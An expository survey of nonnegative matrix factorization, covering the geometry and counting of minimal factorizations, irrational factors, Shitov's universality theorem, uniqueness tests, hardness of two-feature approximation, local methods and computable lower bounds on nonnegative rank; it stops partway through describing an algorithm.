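A matrix can have different factorizations that use the same minimal number of features, and lower bounds such as Rothvoss's concern only that number. In *Stochastic factorizations, sandwiched simplices and the topology of the space of explanations* (2003), Mond, Smith and van Straten studied the set of all factorizations of a matrix as a geometric object. The "explanations" are hidden quantities like those of Suppes and Zanotti, each of which accounts for the correlation in a table of probabilities. The "sandwiched simplices" are simplices that fit between the inner and outer polytopes.

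### Squares and isolated triangles

For a matrix of rank two, the data points lie on a segment inside the outer segment. Each feature can lie anywhere from one end of the data to the corresponding end of the outer segment, independently of the other feature. For the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), one feature can be any (1 − a, a) and the other any (b, 1 − b), with a and b between 0 and ¼. Up to trivial ambiguity, the minimal factorizations therefore form a square. The factorization is unique only if the data reach both ends of the outer segment, as with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

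When the rank and the nonnegative rank are both three, the features are the corners of a triangle, so six coordinates describe them. Suppose that X has no zeros. If it has a factorization WH in which W and H also have no zeros, we can move all three corners slightly in any direction without making an entry negative. If it has no such factorization, every triangle that works is isolated, meaning that no small movement of its corners gives another. Krone and Kubjas (2019) derive this in *Uniqueness of nonnegative matrix factorizations by rigidity theory* from the analysis by Mond and colleagues. They also found that, with four or more features, some matrices have no factorization free of zeros, yet the features can still move in some directions.

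A unique factorization must contain zeros, since otherwise slightly different features could also produce X. Krone and Kubjas proved that if X is strictly positive and every factorization of X with r = rank(X) features contains a zero, then arbitrarily small changes to X can raise its nonnegative rank above r without changing its ordinary rank.

### Counting minimal factorizations

A matrix can have very many isolated factorizations. The two-triangle matrix of Vavasis has rank three and exactly two minimal factorizations. Placing p copies of it along the diagonal, with zeros elsewhere, gives a matrix of rank 3p with exactly 2ᵖ minimal factorizations up to trivial ambiguity.

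This holds because no rank-one term can be positive in two blocks, and each block needs at least three terms because its rank is three. A factorization with 3p features therefore gives every block exactly three, and each block can use either of its two triangles independently of the others.

With 20 copies, an 80-by-80 matrix has 1,048,576 minimal factorizations, each with 60 features. Each of the 120 candidate features appears in exactly half of the factorizations. Similarly, p copies of the hexagon gadget of Arora and colleagues, which has N triangles instead of two, give Nᵖ factorizations. Ten copies with N = 1,000 form a 30,000-by-60 matrix that has 10³⁰ minimal factorizations, each with 30 features.

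The 4-by-4 matrix from 1974, whose nonnegative rank exceeds its rank, also has exactly two minimal factorizations, IX and XI. Its eight ones form a cycle in which neighbours alternately share a row and a column. A rank-one term can be positive at no more than two of these ones, and those two must be neighbours, so four terms must split the cycle into four pairs of neighbours. The pairs lie either all in rows, which gives IX, or all in columns, which gives XI.

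### A rational matrix with irrational features

Cohen and Rothblum asked in 1993 whether every rational matrix has a minimal factorization that is also rational. Chistikov, Kiefer and colleagues (2016), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Requires Irrationality*, found a rational matrix that does not. The matrix has rank four and contains eleven data points of length six. Its nonnegative rank is five, but every factorization with five features contains irrational numbers. If W and H must be rational, six features are necessary, and the factorization X = XI has six.

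The irrationality comes from six of the data points, which lie on two neighbouring faces of the three-dimensional outer polytope, three on each face. Enclosing the three points on a face requires three features on that face, so five features are enough only if the two triangles they form share a corner, which must lie on the edge where the faces meet. Let u, between 0 and 1, be the position of this corner on the edge.

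On one face, the outer polygon has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, ½) and (0, 1), and the shared corner is at (u, 0). The data points are (¾, ⅛), (¾, ½) and (3/11, 17/22). We can assume that two sides of the triangle touch the data, because otherwise we could tilt them until they do. The triangle is then determined by u:

1. The side from (u, 0) through (¾, ⅛) reaches the right edge at (1, v/2), where v = (1 − u)/(3 − 4u).
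2. The side from there through (¾, ½) reaches the slanted top edge at (1 − w, (1 + w)/2), where w = (1 − v)/(3 − 4v).
3. The last side returns to (u, 0), and (3/11, 17/22) must not lie outside it.

After we substitute for v and w, the last condition becomes u² − 4u + 2 ≤ 0 when u is below 5/8. The smaller root of this quadratic is 2 − √2, so u must be at least 2 − √2, or about 0.586. The other face leads to the same quadratic with the inequality reversed, so u can be at most 2 − √2. The shared corner therefore has only one possible position, which is irrational. Each side of a triangle makes the position of one corner a ratio of linear functions of the position of the previous one. Closing the triangle gives a quadratic equation, which can have irrational roots even when all its coefficients are rational.

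This argument assumes that the two triangles share exactly one corner and that their corners lie on the two faces. To exclude other factorizations, Chistikov and colleagues looked at two columns of X. Three of the six data points have a zero in the first column, and the other three have a zero in the second. Since features cannot cancel, each group of three can use only features that share its zero. Each group is linearly independent, so it needs at least three such features. With only five features, at least one must have both zeros. If exactly one does, the calculation above applies. If two do, only three features remain, so at least one group can use just one feature besides those two. That group's triangle then has two corners on the shared edge, and no such triangle can contain all three of the group's points.

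Three features with both zeros would be harder to exclude, because features can lie outside the space spanned by the data. The remaining five data points rule out this case because they lie very close to the five irrational features, though their own coordinates are rational.

The resulting minimal factorization is unique up to trivial ambiguity, so even a canonical feature basis can require irrational numbers. Replacing √2 with −√2 everywhere would also satisfy X = WH, but it would move the shared corner to 2 + √2, far beyond the end of the edge, and make some entries negative. The five features span only four dimensions, so the example is also an exception to a remark in *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing* (2012) that factorizations with linearly dependent features are typically not unique.

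Shitov independently found a whole-number matrix with no rational minimal factorization. A table with rows (y, 1) and (2, y), where y is free, illustrates the idea. It has rank one only if y² = 2, so y must be √2. Shitov's method from the hardness proof for 0/1 matrices turns such a table into an ordinary matrix by replacing a free entry with ordinary numbers and adding four features.

Cohen and Rothblum proved that rational factors always suffice for a rational matrix of rank at most two, and in 2015 Kubjas and colleagues proved the same for nonnegative rank at most three. Shitov found a matrix whose rank and nonnegative rank are both five and whose factors need numbers that cannot be obtained from its entries by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. That matrix has irrational entries, and according to *A Universality Theorem for Nested Polytopes*, it was still open in 2019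 whether a rational matrix with equal rank and nonnegative rank could require irrational factors.

### Every polynomial equation is a factorization problem

Shitov then proved that the set of factorizations can be as complicated as the solution set of any polynomial equation. Let f be a polynomial in n variables with rational coefficients. The universality theorem provides a nonnegative rational matrix X and a number k such that the set of factorizations of X with k features is strongly equivalent to the set of zeros of f whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. An algorithm can compute X and k from f in polynomial time if the exponents in f are not too large.

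Shitov describes a factorization by its k rank-one tables, listed in dictionary order. Rescaling a feature and its coefficients by inverse factors doesn't change these tables, and the fixed order makes reordered copies count as the same factorization.

Two sets are strongly equivalent if a chain of rational projections, used in either direction, and reorderings of the coordinates leads from one to the other. A rational projection deletes the last few coordinates of every point in a set. Each resulting point must come from exactly one original point, and the deleted coordinates must be fixed rational functions (ratios of polynomials) of the remaining ones. Strongly equivalent sets have the same number of points and the same shape, and one contains a point with rational coordinates exactly when the other does.

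So we can choose an equation and get a matrix whose factorizations match its solutions:

| Equation | Solutions between 0 and 1 | Factorizations of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 2x² = 1 | 1/√2 | one, with irrational entries |
| (3x − 1)(3x − 2) = 0 | ⅓ and ⅔ | two |
| (x − ½)² + (y − ½)² = 1/16 | a circle | a closed loop |

In the last case, the features can change continuously and return to where they started, without ever leaving the set of exact factorizations.

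The proof builds the equation from small tables with free entries. A table with rows (v, u₁) and (u₂, 1) has rank one exactly when v = u₁u₂, which encodes multiplication. For addition, let the features be (y₁, 1, 0) and (y₂, 0, 1). A data point (L, s₁, s₂) must then be s₁ times the first feature plus s₂ times the second, so L = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂. Further gadgets force free entries in different places to be equal, and then replace all free entries with ordinary numbers. This adds four features for each variable and five for each of its occurrences. The number of features therefore grows with the equation, so the theorem is consistent with the polynomial-time algorithms for a fixed number of features.

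Dobbins, Holmsen and Miltzow proved the corresponding result for nested polytopes in *A Universality Theorem for Nested Polytopes*. The problem is to find a polytope with k corners between a given inner polytope and a given outer polytope. For any system of polynomial equations with integer coefficients and a bounded solution set, there is an instance whose solution set, ignoring the order of the corners, is rationally equivalent to that of the system. This means that there is a continuous one-to-one map between the two sets with a continuous inverse, and that both the map and its inverse are given by rational functions. Dobbins, Holmsen and Miltzow credit the theorem to Shitov, because it follows from the matrix version and Cohen and Rothblum's translation, but they contribute a direct geometric proof.

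That proof needs only two kinds of constraint, xy = 1 and x + y + z = 5/2, and both have simple geometric forms. A line that meets the two axes at (1 + x, 0) and (0, 1 + y) passes through (1, 1) exactly when xy = 1, so a data point at (1, 1) can enforce this constraint on two corners of the middle polytope. For the sum, three corners slide along parallel segments, at heights x, y and z. A data point at height 5/6 above the centre of the three segments lies in the corners' triangle exactly when the average of x, y and z is 5/6. To illustrate the theorem, Dobbins and colleagues give an instance whose solutions form a torus, the surface of a ring.

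### Why the problem is probably not in NP

The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. A problem is complete for it if each can be translated into the other in polynomial time. Deciding whether rank+(X) ≤ k is complete for the existential theory of the reals because Cohen and Rothblum's system of equations provides a translation into it and Shitov's theorem provides one back. The nested polytope problem is also complete for it.

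NP is contained in the class of problems that reduce to the existential theory of the reals. This class is contained in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Researchers widely believe that the three classes are different.

The simplest way to show that the problem is in NP would be to use W and H as the short proof of a "yes" answer. This fails for the matrix found by Chistikov and colleagues, because its factors must have irrational entries, and rounding them would generally break the equality X = WH. As they point out, the problem could still be in NP, since some other kind of proof might be short.

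Even rational factors can be too long to write down. In the equations x₁ = ½, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on, each step doubles the number of binary digits, so x₁₀₁ has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. We can combine the equations into one by moving all terms to the left-hand side, squaring each left-hand side and adding the squares. By Shitov's theorem, some matrix of moderate size then has only one factorization with k features, and a number of this length determines its entries.

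The general problem is complete for ∃R, the class of problems that reduce to the existential theory of the reals, so if short proofs of any kind existed for every matrix, all of ∃R would be in NP. Vavasis had left open whether the problem is in NP. It is not unless NP equals ∃R, so the common description of it as NP-complete is probably wrong. Shitov noted in 2016 that a universality theorem had yet to be discovered for the equal-rank case, which is the subject of Vavasis's theorem.

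Requiring rational factors may make the problem even harder. Shitov's theorem reduces the problem of deciding whether a polynomial equation has a rational solution to a question about nonnegative rank over the rationals. According to a well-known conjecture, no algorithm can decide this for all polynomial equations. No algorithm is known for computing nonnegative rank over the rationals.

Under some restrictions, the problem is in NP. *On Rationality of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Chistikov, Kiefer and colleagues, 2017) considers the case where no two features used by the same data point are positive in the same column. In topic modelling, this means that each document combines only topics that share no words. Under this condition, a minimal factorization with rational entries always exists, and the problem is NP-complete.

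Extra constraints can also make the problem harder. *Constrained Nonnegative Gram Feasibility is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Majumdar, 2026) considers symmetric factorizations HHᵀ, where Hᵀ is H with rows and columns exchanged. The input fixes some entries of the product and imposes linear equations on others. Deciding whether a suitable nonnegative H exists is complete for the existential theory of the reals even when H has only two columns, because the rows (x, 1) and (y, 1) have the inner product xy + 1, which lets the linear equations express any multiplication. Without the added equations, the complexity of the symmetric problem remains open.

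### Testing whether other factorizations lie nearby

A quick check can sometimes show that a factorization is not unique. Suppose that every data point that uses a feature hₖ also uses another feature hₗ. We can then replace hₖ with hₖ + t·hₗ for a small positive t, and subtract t times the coefficient of hₖ from the coefficient of hₗ. The product stays the same, and for small enough t no coefficient becomes negative. In a unique factorization, therefore, every ordered pair of features must have a data point that uses the first without the second. The same must hold with rows and columns exchanged.

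Krone and Kubjas developed a stronger test for the equal-rank case, using ideas from rigidity theory. Rigidity theory studies whether a framework of bars and joints can flex without changing the length of any bar. Here the question is whether the features can move without changing WH or making an entry of W or H negative.

In the equal-rank case, any other factorization has the form (WQ⁻¹)(QH) for an invertible r-by-r matrix Q. To study factorizations close to the original, write Q = I + tD with t small. To first order, H changes by tDH and W by −tWD. Positive entries stay positive if t is small enough, so only the zeros matter:

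- where H has a zero, the entry of DH must not be negative;
- where W has a zero, the entry of WD must not be positive.

The diagonal entries of D only rescale features and do not appear in these conditions. If the conditions force every other entry of D to be zero, the factorization is infinitesimally rigid. Krone and Kubjas proved that such a factorization is also locally rigid, which means that the only other factorizations in some neighbourhood of it are rescaled copies.

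Each zero in W or H gives one linear inequality in the r² − r off-diagonal entries of D, so linear programming can carry out the test. If there are at most r² − r inequalities, they have a nonzero solution. An infinitesimally rigid factorization therefore needs at least r² − r + 1 zeros in total, which is 7 for three features and 91 for ten.

The left triangle of the two-triangle matrix has ten zeros, five in each factor. Writing dₖₗ for the entries of D, they give these conditions:

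```
zeros of H:   d13 ≥ 0    d23 ≥ 0
              d12 + d13 ≥ 0    d21 + d23 ≥ 0    d31 + d32 ≥ 0

zeros of W:   d31 ≤ 0    d32 ≤ 0
              d13 + d23 ≤ 0    2·d12 + d32 ≤ 0    2·d21 + d31 ≤ 0
```

Both d13 and d23 are nonnegative and their sum is at most zero, so both are zero. By the same reasoning, d31 and d32 are zero. The remaining conditions then make d12 and d21 zero. So the left triangle passes the test, and by symmetry so does the right one. Both factorizations are therefore locally unique, but neither is globally unique.

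No refinement based on the zeros of W and H can fix this. Adding the row (1, 3, 1, 3) to the matrix adds a data point at (¼, ¼) in the square. This point lies inside the left triangle but outside the right one, so the left triangle now gives the only minimal factorization. But the new point's coefficients, 5/2, ½ and ½, are all nonzero, so the conditions on D do not change, and the test gives the same result for a matrix with two minimal factorizations as for a matrix with one.

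Krone and Kubjas proved more generally that any locally rigid factorization becomes globally unique after we add at most r suitable strictly positive rows to W and at most r suitable strictly positive columns to H. The added data points lie close to the features and so exclude any simplex that is far from the original.

A factorization can also fail the test and still be locally unique. Krone and Kubjas give an example with four features and only 12 zeros, one fewer than the test requires. One corner of the tetrahedron lies on an edge of the outer polytope and can slide along it to first order, but the second derivatives show that moving the corner either way would leave a data point outside the tetrahedron.

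Failing the test does rule out local uniqueness if the inequalities' coefficient vectors are as linearly independent as their number and dimension allow. The algorithm printed in the paper checks this condition before the rigidity test and, if it does not hold, reports that the factorization is not infinitesimally rigid. That would be wrong for the left triangle, where the inequalities for d13, d23 and d13 + d23 are dependent. The rigidity test should therefore come first.

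Krone and Kubjas suggest looking for distant solutions by running a numerical search many times from different starting points. If the search always returns the same factorization, that is evidence of uniqueness but not a proof. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) reviews conditions that guarantee global uniqueness. These typically require the data to be spread widely enough across the faces of the region that contains them.

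### How hard it is to decide uniqueness

A brief literature search found no theorem that determines the complexity of deciding whether a minimal factorization is unique. For a fixed number of features, Wang and Yuan's algorithm decides this in polynomial time if a rational factorization is already known. Shitov's universality theorem implies a lower bound when the number of features can grow.

Take any polynomial f in the variables x₁, …, xₙ, add a variable t, and let

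g = t²(1 − t)² + t²f² + (1 − t)²(x₁² + … + xₙ²).

Since g is a sum of squares, it is zero only when every term is zero. The first term is zero only if t is 0 or 1. If t = 0, all the xᵢ must be zero. If t = 1, f must be zero. So g has one zero known in advance, and one more for every zero of f. Shitov's construction turns g into a matrix X and a number k. The factorization corresponding to the known zero is the only one with k features exactly when f has no zero with all coordinates between 0 and 1.

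Deciding uniqueness is therefore at least as hard as deciding that a polynomial equation has no real solution, even when one factorization is known. If the known factorization is rational, it is also no harder, because a second factorization is a solution to a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. The lower bound depends on the universality theorem, so it does not extend to the equal-rank case.

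## 2012–2026: when the data are only approximately factorable

Adding a small random error to every entry of a matrix almost always raises its ordinary rank, and therefore its nonnegative rank, to min(m, n). One of the trivial factorizations X = IX and X = XI is then minimal, so the exact nonnegative rank of measured data reveals little about structure. Analysts instead choose r in advance and look for nonnegative W and H that minimise ‖X − WH‖², the sum of the squared entries of X − WH.

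Vavasis's theorem makes this problem NP-hard when r is part of the input, since exact factorization is the case of zero error, but the theorem doesn't cover fixed r. For fixed r, Moitra's algorithm decides in polynomial time whether zero error is possible, but it doesn't find the smallest error when the answer is no. Gillis and Glineur (2008), in *Nonnegative Factorization and The Maximum Edge Biclique Problem*, described the case r = 2 as open, and Lindy, Noferini and Van Dooren (2025), in *On rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, still knew of no answer. The case matters in practice because some clustering methods repeatedly split data in two with a two-feature approximation. Researchers have used these methods on documents, hyperspectral images and scans of brain tumours.

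### A guarantee that loses a square root

Arora and colleagues proved that a good approximation is within reach if an even better one exists. Write ‖X‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X, and suppose that some nonnegative factorization with r features has an error ‖X − WH‖ of at most ε‖X‖. Their algorithm then finds nonnegative factors with r features and an error of at most

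O(√ε · r^(1/4)) ‖X‖.

The running time is poly(m, n) · 2^poly(r log(1/ε)), which is polynomial in the size of the matrix when r and ε are fixed.

The square root weakens the guarantee considerably. If ten features can fit the data to within 1 percent, the theorem gives an error bound of about 18 percent, ignoring the constant. A bound of 1 percent requires data that ten features can fit to within about 0.003 percent.

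The theorem guarantees neither the smallest possible error nor features close to those that generated the data. No algorithm could guarantee such features for all matrices, since the two-triangle matrix has two quite different sets of features even without noise. Arora and colleagues' faster algorithm can also tolerate noise when the data are separable, meaning that each feature has a column in which it alone is positive.

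### When ordinary linear algebra is enough

If W and H may have negative entries, the singular value decomposition gives the best approximation of any given rank. With one feature, it also solves the nonnegative problem. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a nonnegative matrix has a pair of nonnegative leading singular vectors, and their product, suitably scaled, is the best rank-one approximation. One can also see this by taking any rank-one approximation wh and replacing the entries of w and h by their absolute values. Since every entry of X is nonnegative, making a negative entry of wh positive cannot move it farther from the corresponding entry of X.

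With two features this trick fails, because taking the absolute value of each entry in a sum of two rank-one matrices may not give a matrix of rank two. However, any nonnegative matrix of rank two has an exact nonnegative factorization with two features. So if the best unconstrained rank-two approximation has no negative entries, we can factor it exactly, and that factorization is optimal.

Here is a small matrix for which it does have negative entries, with its best rank-two approximation on the right:

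```
2 1 0         1.85   1.21  -0.15
1 2 1    ≈    1.21   1.71   1.21
0 1 2        -0.15   1.21   1.85
```

The squared error is 0.34. Setting the two negative entries to zero would produce a matrix of rank three, which two features cannot reproduce. Every nonnegative approximation with two features has a squared error larger than 0.34, and the singular value decomposition does not show which is best.

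### Fitting one feature to what the others leave over

A popular method, hierarchical alternating least squares (HALS), improves one feature at a time. It subtracts the contributions of all the other features from X, which leaves a residual R, and then looks for a nonnegative rank-one table wh close to R. For a fixed h, the best w is Rhᵀ/‖h‖² with any negative entries replaced by zero. The best h for a fixed w has a similar formula, so HALS alternates between updating w and h.

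Gillis and Glineur asked whether one could find the best w and h together. The absolute-value trick no longer applies here, because the other features may overshoot and leave negative entries in the residual. Gillis and Glineur proved that finding the best nonnegative rank-one approximation of a matrix that may have negative entries is NP-hard.

The proof starts from a 0/1 matrix that records which of m customers bought which of n products. The task is to choose customers and products so that every chosen customer bought every chosen product, and the number of these purchases is as large as possible. This is the maximum edge biclique problem, which is NP-hard. The proof then replaces every zero in the matrix with −d, where d² is at least the number of ones.

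Suppose the best table wh were positive at some −d. In the block of rows where w is positive and columns where h is positive, every small change to w and h is allowed, so wh is a local minimum of the problem without sign conditions. For rank-one approximation, every such local minimum is global. A table with a single nonzero entry can match one −d in the block exactly, which reduces the squared error by d², at least as much as all the ones contribute. The best unconstrained error is therefore at most the sum of the squared negative entries. But wh has a larger error than that, because it is positive throughout the block, and a positive value is farther from a negative entry than zero is. This contradiction shows that the best table is zero at every −d. It must then equal one on some block of ones and zero elsewhere, which lowers the squared error by the number of ones in the block, so finding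 the best table means finding the largest block of ones.

Gillis and Glineur extended the result to any fixed number of features by repeating the matrix along a diagonal and setting every other entry to −d. They noted that the result suggested, but did not prove, that approximating a nonnegative matrix is hard with two or more features. A proof would need a nonnegative matrix that forces one feature into a known position, leaving a residual with the right signs.

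### Hiding a clique in two features

Vandaele constructed such a matrix in October 2026 and proved that finding the best approximation with two features is strongly NP-hard. The proof is a reduction from deciding whether a graph with N vertices contains a clique of J vertices.

The matrix has N + 1 rows and columns. Its top-left block has a large number d = 20N³ on the diagonal, a one for each edge and a zero for each pair of vertices without an edge. The last row and column consist of d, apart from the corner, which is (1 + 1/N)d². Vandaele's example is a graph with six vertices, so d = 4,320 and the corner is 7d²/6 = 21,772,800:

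```
d  1  1  1  0  1    d
1  d  1  0  1  0    d
1  1  d  1  0  1    d
1  0  1  d  0  1    d
0  1  0  0  d  1    d
1  0  1  1  1  d    d
d  d  d  d  d  d  7d²/6
```

The last row and column contain such large numbers that any good approximation has to match them closely. Exactly one rank-one table matches them perfectly. Its entries in the top-left block are all 4,320 × 4,320 / 21,772,800 = 6/7. Subtracting this dominant table from X leaves a residual C in the top-left block and zeros elsewhere:

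| Entry of the residual | In general | Six vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | d − N/(N + 1) | 4,319.14 |
| Edge | 1/(N + 1) | 1/7 |
| No edge | −N/(N + 1) | −6/7 |

The other feature can now correct this residual. A positive correction helps a little on an edge and hurts where there is no edge. Because of the large diagonal, a symmetric correction λzzᵀ is as good as any other, where z is a nonnegative column with ‖z‖ = 1. With the best λ, it lowers the squared error by (zᵀCz)². If z spreads its weight equally over a clique of J vertices, then

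zᵀCz = d − 1 + J/(N + 1),

so each additional member of the clique adds 1/(N + 1). Including a pair without an edge costs N times as much as an edge gains, and an earlier theorem of Belachew and Gillis implies that no z does better than a largest clique. The smallest error with the dominant table held fixed therefore encodes the size of the largest clique. In the example, that clique is {1, 3, 4, 6}:

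| Vertices in the clique used for the correction | Squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93,274,982.86 |
| 2 | 93,273,748.80 |
| 3 | 93,272,514.69 |
| 4 | 93,271,280.55 |

In an arbitrary approximation, the dominant table can change too, and this could in principle reduce the error more than an extra clique member does. Vandaele bounds this reduction. If the approximation misses the last row and column by a total squared error of β, the block of values near 6/7 barely changes, because the entries in that row and column are huge, and the error in the rest of the matrix falls by at most about 8.4N√β. The miss itself adds about 0.98β, so the net reduction is never more than 18N². Corrections with some negative entries, which are possible because the dominant table can compensate for them, account for at most another 2N². The total of 20N² does not depend on d, whereas the difference in error between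 consecutive clique sizes is more than d/N. Choosing d = 20N³ makes that difference larger than any possible reduction.

For six vertices, the differences are about 1,234 and the bound on the saving is 720. A heuristic found a two-feature approximation with a squared error of 93,271,277.58, which is 2.97 below the last value in the table. After subtracting the rank-one table that matches this approximation's last row and column, Vandaele obtained a correction of about 1,079.89 for every pair of vertices in {1, 3, 4, 6}. All entries involving vertices 2 and 5 were below 0.003 in absolute value, so the clique can be read from the correction.

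### How much the theorem rules out

The differences that encode the clique are tiny compared with the total error. A correction on a single vertex, which requires no search, has a squared error only 0.004 percent above that of the four-vertex clique. So the theorem does not exclude fast algorithms that always come within one percent of the smallest error. But all the numbers in the construction are bounded by a fixed power of N, so a precision of one part in a fixed power of N is enough to distinguish clique sizes. Therefore, unless P = NP, no algorithm can come within a factor 1 + δ of the smallest squared error for every δ > 0 in time polynomial in both the size of the matrix and 1/δ.

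The guarantee of Arora and colleagues is too coarse to conflict with this. On the six-vertex matrix, the best error is about 0.04 percent of ‖X‖, and their theorem allows an error more than 50 times larger, again ignoring the constant.

Exact and approximate factorization differ especially sharply when there are two features. X has an exact factorization with two features whenever its rank is at most two, which Gaussian elimination can check. If X has rank two, the features must lie in the plane that the data span, whereas an approximation also requires choosing the plane.

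| Features | Exact factorization | Best approximation of a nonnegative X | Best approximation of an X with signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| r = 2 | polynomial | strongly NP-hard | NP-hard |
| r part of the input | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In a related problem, X must be close to the matrix obtained by raising the absolute value of each entry of WH to a fixed power. *On the Complexity of Low-Rank Matrix Signing and Entrywise Power Matrix Factorization* (2026) proved that this problem, too, is easy for r = 1 and becomes hard at r = 2, where it is strongly NP-hard.

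Vandaele's matrices are symmetric and have exact factorizations of the form WWᵀ with more than two features. The two-feature approximation that a clique provides also has this form, so the proof covers the symmetric problem X ≈ WWᵀ, which researchers use to cluster the vertices of graphs. The proof does not settle whether the problem stays hard for matrices of zeros and ones, since the largest entry in the construction grows like N⁶. Vandaele also asks what happens when the best unconstrained approximation has just one negative entry.

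A few weeks earlier, on 11 September 2026, Colbrook had posted an AI-generated proof of NP-hardness for two features in a public repository of open problems in numerical linear algebra, where AI agents had verified it. Vandaele had already begun work on the construction, which continues the earlier work on cliques and bicliques. Vandaele also used AI, mainly for two of the inequalities that bound the saving from moving both tables.

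### What local methods reach

In practice, nearly everyone uses local methods such as hierarchical alternating least squares (HALS). With H fixed, finding the best W is a convex problem, and vice versa, so a method can alternate between the two without ever increasing the error. Lee and Seung's widely used multiplicative updates do this by multiplying each entry of W and H by a nonnegative ratio, so an entry that reaches zero stays zero. Gillis and Glineur proved that keeping every entry above a small positive constant makes the updates approach only stationary points. At a stationary point, no small change gives a first-order improvement, but a better factorization may exist elsewhere.

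A signed residual shows how alternation can get stuck:

```
 1 -3 -3
-3  1  1
-3  1  1
```

The best nonnegative rank-one table covers the four ones in the lower right and reduces the squared error by four. If HALS starts with a table that is positive only in the upper left corner, its formulas return the same w and h, so the reduction stays at one.

Nonnegativity can also create traps in problems that otherwise have none. Let the target be the 2-by-2 matrix with a one in the lower right corner and zeros elsewhere, and approximate it by hᵀh with h = (a, b) and a, b ≥ 0. The errors are p = a² and q = b² − 1 on the diagonal and s = ab in the other two places. The ordinary squared error p² + q² + 2s² has no local minimum except the correct answer, (0, 1). Now distort the measure of error slightly, as incomplete measurements might, to

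p² + q² + 2s² + 0.02pq − 0.02qs.

The correct answer still has error zero, but there is a new local minimum at (0.1, 0), with an error of 0.9999. Decreasing b would reduce the error, but b cannot be negative. Similar local minima exist however small the distortion is. This one is very shallow, though. Once b exceeds about 0.001, the error falls below 0.9999 and a descent method can escape.

Experiments suggest that algorithms rarely get stuck in poor local minima on typical data. *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* compared the results of different algorithms in more than 400 settings, on real and synthetic data, and found distinct local minima in only four. Slow progress was a bigger problem, because many methods spend a long time on plateaus where the error hardly falls. The paper's method starts from the singular value decomposition and rotates the factors, without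 changing their product, until they are as close to nonnegative as possible. If the rotation removes every negative entry, the result is a global optimum, since no nonnegative approximation can have a lower error than the best unconstrained one of the same rank. This happened in several audio examples and on a dense synthetic data set, where the method took 106 seconds and some of its competitors took hours.

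The unconstrained optimum is a useful check even when no such rotation exists. If a local method's error is 2 percent above that optimum, it is at most 2 percent above the error of the best nonnegative approximation.

Agreement between algorithms is weaker evidence about the features themselves, because the 400 comparisons counted two solutions as equivalent even if their factors differed by a rotation, and not just by reordering and rescaling. Two sets of features related by a rotation can be quite different and still give exactly the same product WH.

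## 2013–2026: computing bounds that certify the nonnegative rank

An explicit factorization gives an upper bound on the nonnegative rank, and a certificate gives a lower bound. When the two bounds agree, we know the nonnegative rank. The ordinary rank is sometimes a large enough lower bound. Otherwise we need a stronger one, and the algorithms for a fixed number of features are impractical. In *Heuristics for Exact Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Vandaele, Gillis and colleagues (2014) tried two general-purpose solvers on the smallest nontrivial case, a 4-by-4 matrix and three features. Neither produced an answer, and one ran out of memory.

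### The self-scaled bound

Hyperplane separation, the bound Rothvoss used for matchings, compares every rank-one table with the largest entry of X. In a factorization, however, each table must stay below X at every entry. Fawzi and Parrilo (2014), in *Self-scaled bounds for atomic cone ranks*, built a bound on this stronger condition. Call weights L(i, j) admissible if

Σ L(i, j)R(i, j) ≤ 1

for every nonnegative rank-one table R that is nowhere larger than X. The self-scaled bound is the largest value of Σ L(i, j)X(i, j) that admissible weights can give.

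The bound never exceeds the nonnegative rank. If X is a sum of r nonnegative rank-one tables, each table is entrywise at most X, so its weighted sum is at most one. The weighted sum of X is the total of these r weighted sums, so it is at most r.

The bound is also at least as strong as hyperplane separation. In that method, M is the largest entry of X and α is the largest total weight of any block. Every rank-one table with entries between 0 and M has a weighted sum of at most Mα, and this includes all nonnegative rank-one tables whose entries are at most those of X. Dividing the weights by Mα therefore makes them admissible, and they give the same bound as hyperplane separation.

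The hyperplane separation bound and the self-scaled bound differ most when the entries vary in size. A diagonal matrix with entries 1, 0.01 and 0.01 has nonnegative rank three. Hyperplane separation gives 1.02, which proves only that the nonnegative rank is at least two. The self-scaled bound can give each small entry a weight of 100, so it equals three. Like the nonnegative rank, the self-scaled bound doesn't change when rows or columns are rescaled.

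We can work out a small case by hand:

```
1   1
1   ½
```

Give the top left entry the weight −½, the bottom right entry 0 and the other two 1. Let R have rows (a, b) and (c, d). Since ad = bc and d ≤ ½, a is at least 2bc, so the weighted sum is

b + c − a/2 ≤ b + c − bc = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − c) ≤ 1.

The weights are admissible, and the weighted sum of X is 1.5. The rank is a whole number, so it must be at least two.

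No other weights give a better bound. X is half the table with rows (1, 1) and (½, ½), plus half the table with rows (1, ½) and (1, ½), plus a quarter of each table with a single 1 in the top right or bottom left corner and zeros elsewhere. All four are nonnegative rank-one tables that lie below X, and their coefficients add up to 1.5. In general, the self-scaled bound is the smallest total coefficient with which such tables can add up to X. It is a fractional version of the nonnegative rank, which requires every coefficient to be 1.

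The same view connects the self-scaled bound to the rectangle covering bound. If we replace each table by the rectangle where it is positive, the coefficients of the rectangles containing any given positive entry add up to at least one. The rectangles therefore form a fractional cover, and a theorem of Lovász implies that the rectangle covering bound is at most 1 + ln p times the self-scaled bound, where p is the number of positive entries.

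Checking whether weights are admissible is hard because it involves all rank-one tables below X. Fawzi and Parrilo therefore defined a weaker bound that can be computed by semidefinite programming, an efficiently solvable extension of linear programming. This bound uses only weights whose admissibility has a certain kind of algebraic proof. In such a proof, one minus the weighted sum of R's entries equals a sum of squares, plus nonnegative multiples of R(i, j)(X(i, j) − R(i, j)), plus multiples of the 2-by-2 determinants of R, which are zero for a table of rank one. For the matrix above, the weaker bound is 4/3 instead of 3/2. *Lower bounds on matrix factorization ranks via noncommutative polynomial optimization* (2017) developed hierarchies of such bounds for the nonnegative rank and three related ranks.

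### Computing the bound itself

Baeckelant and colleagues wrote the first program that computes the self-scaled bound rather than a relaxation. It keeps a list of rank-one tables below X and repeats these steps:

1. A linear program finds the best weights, taking into account only the tables on the list.
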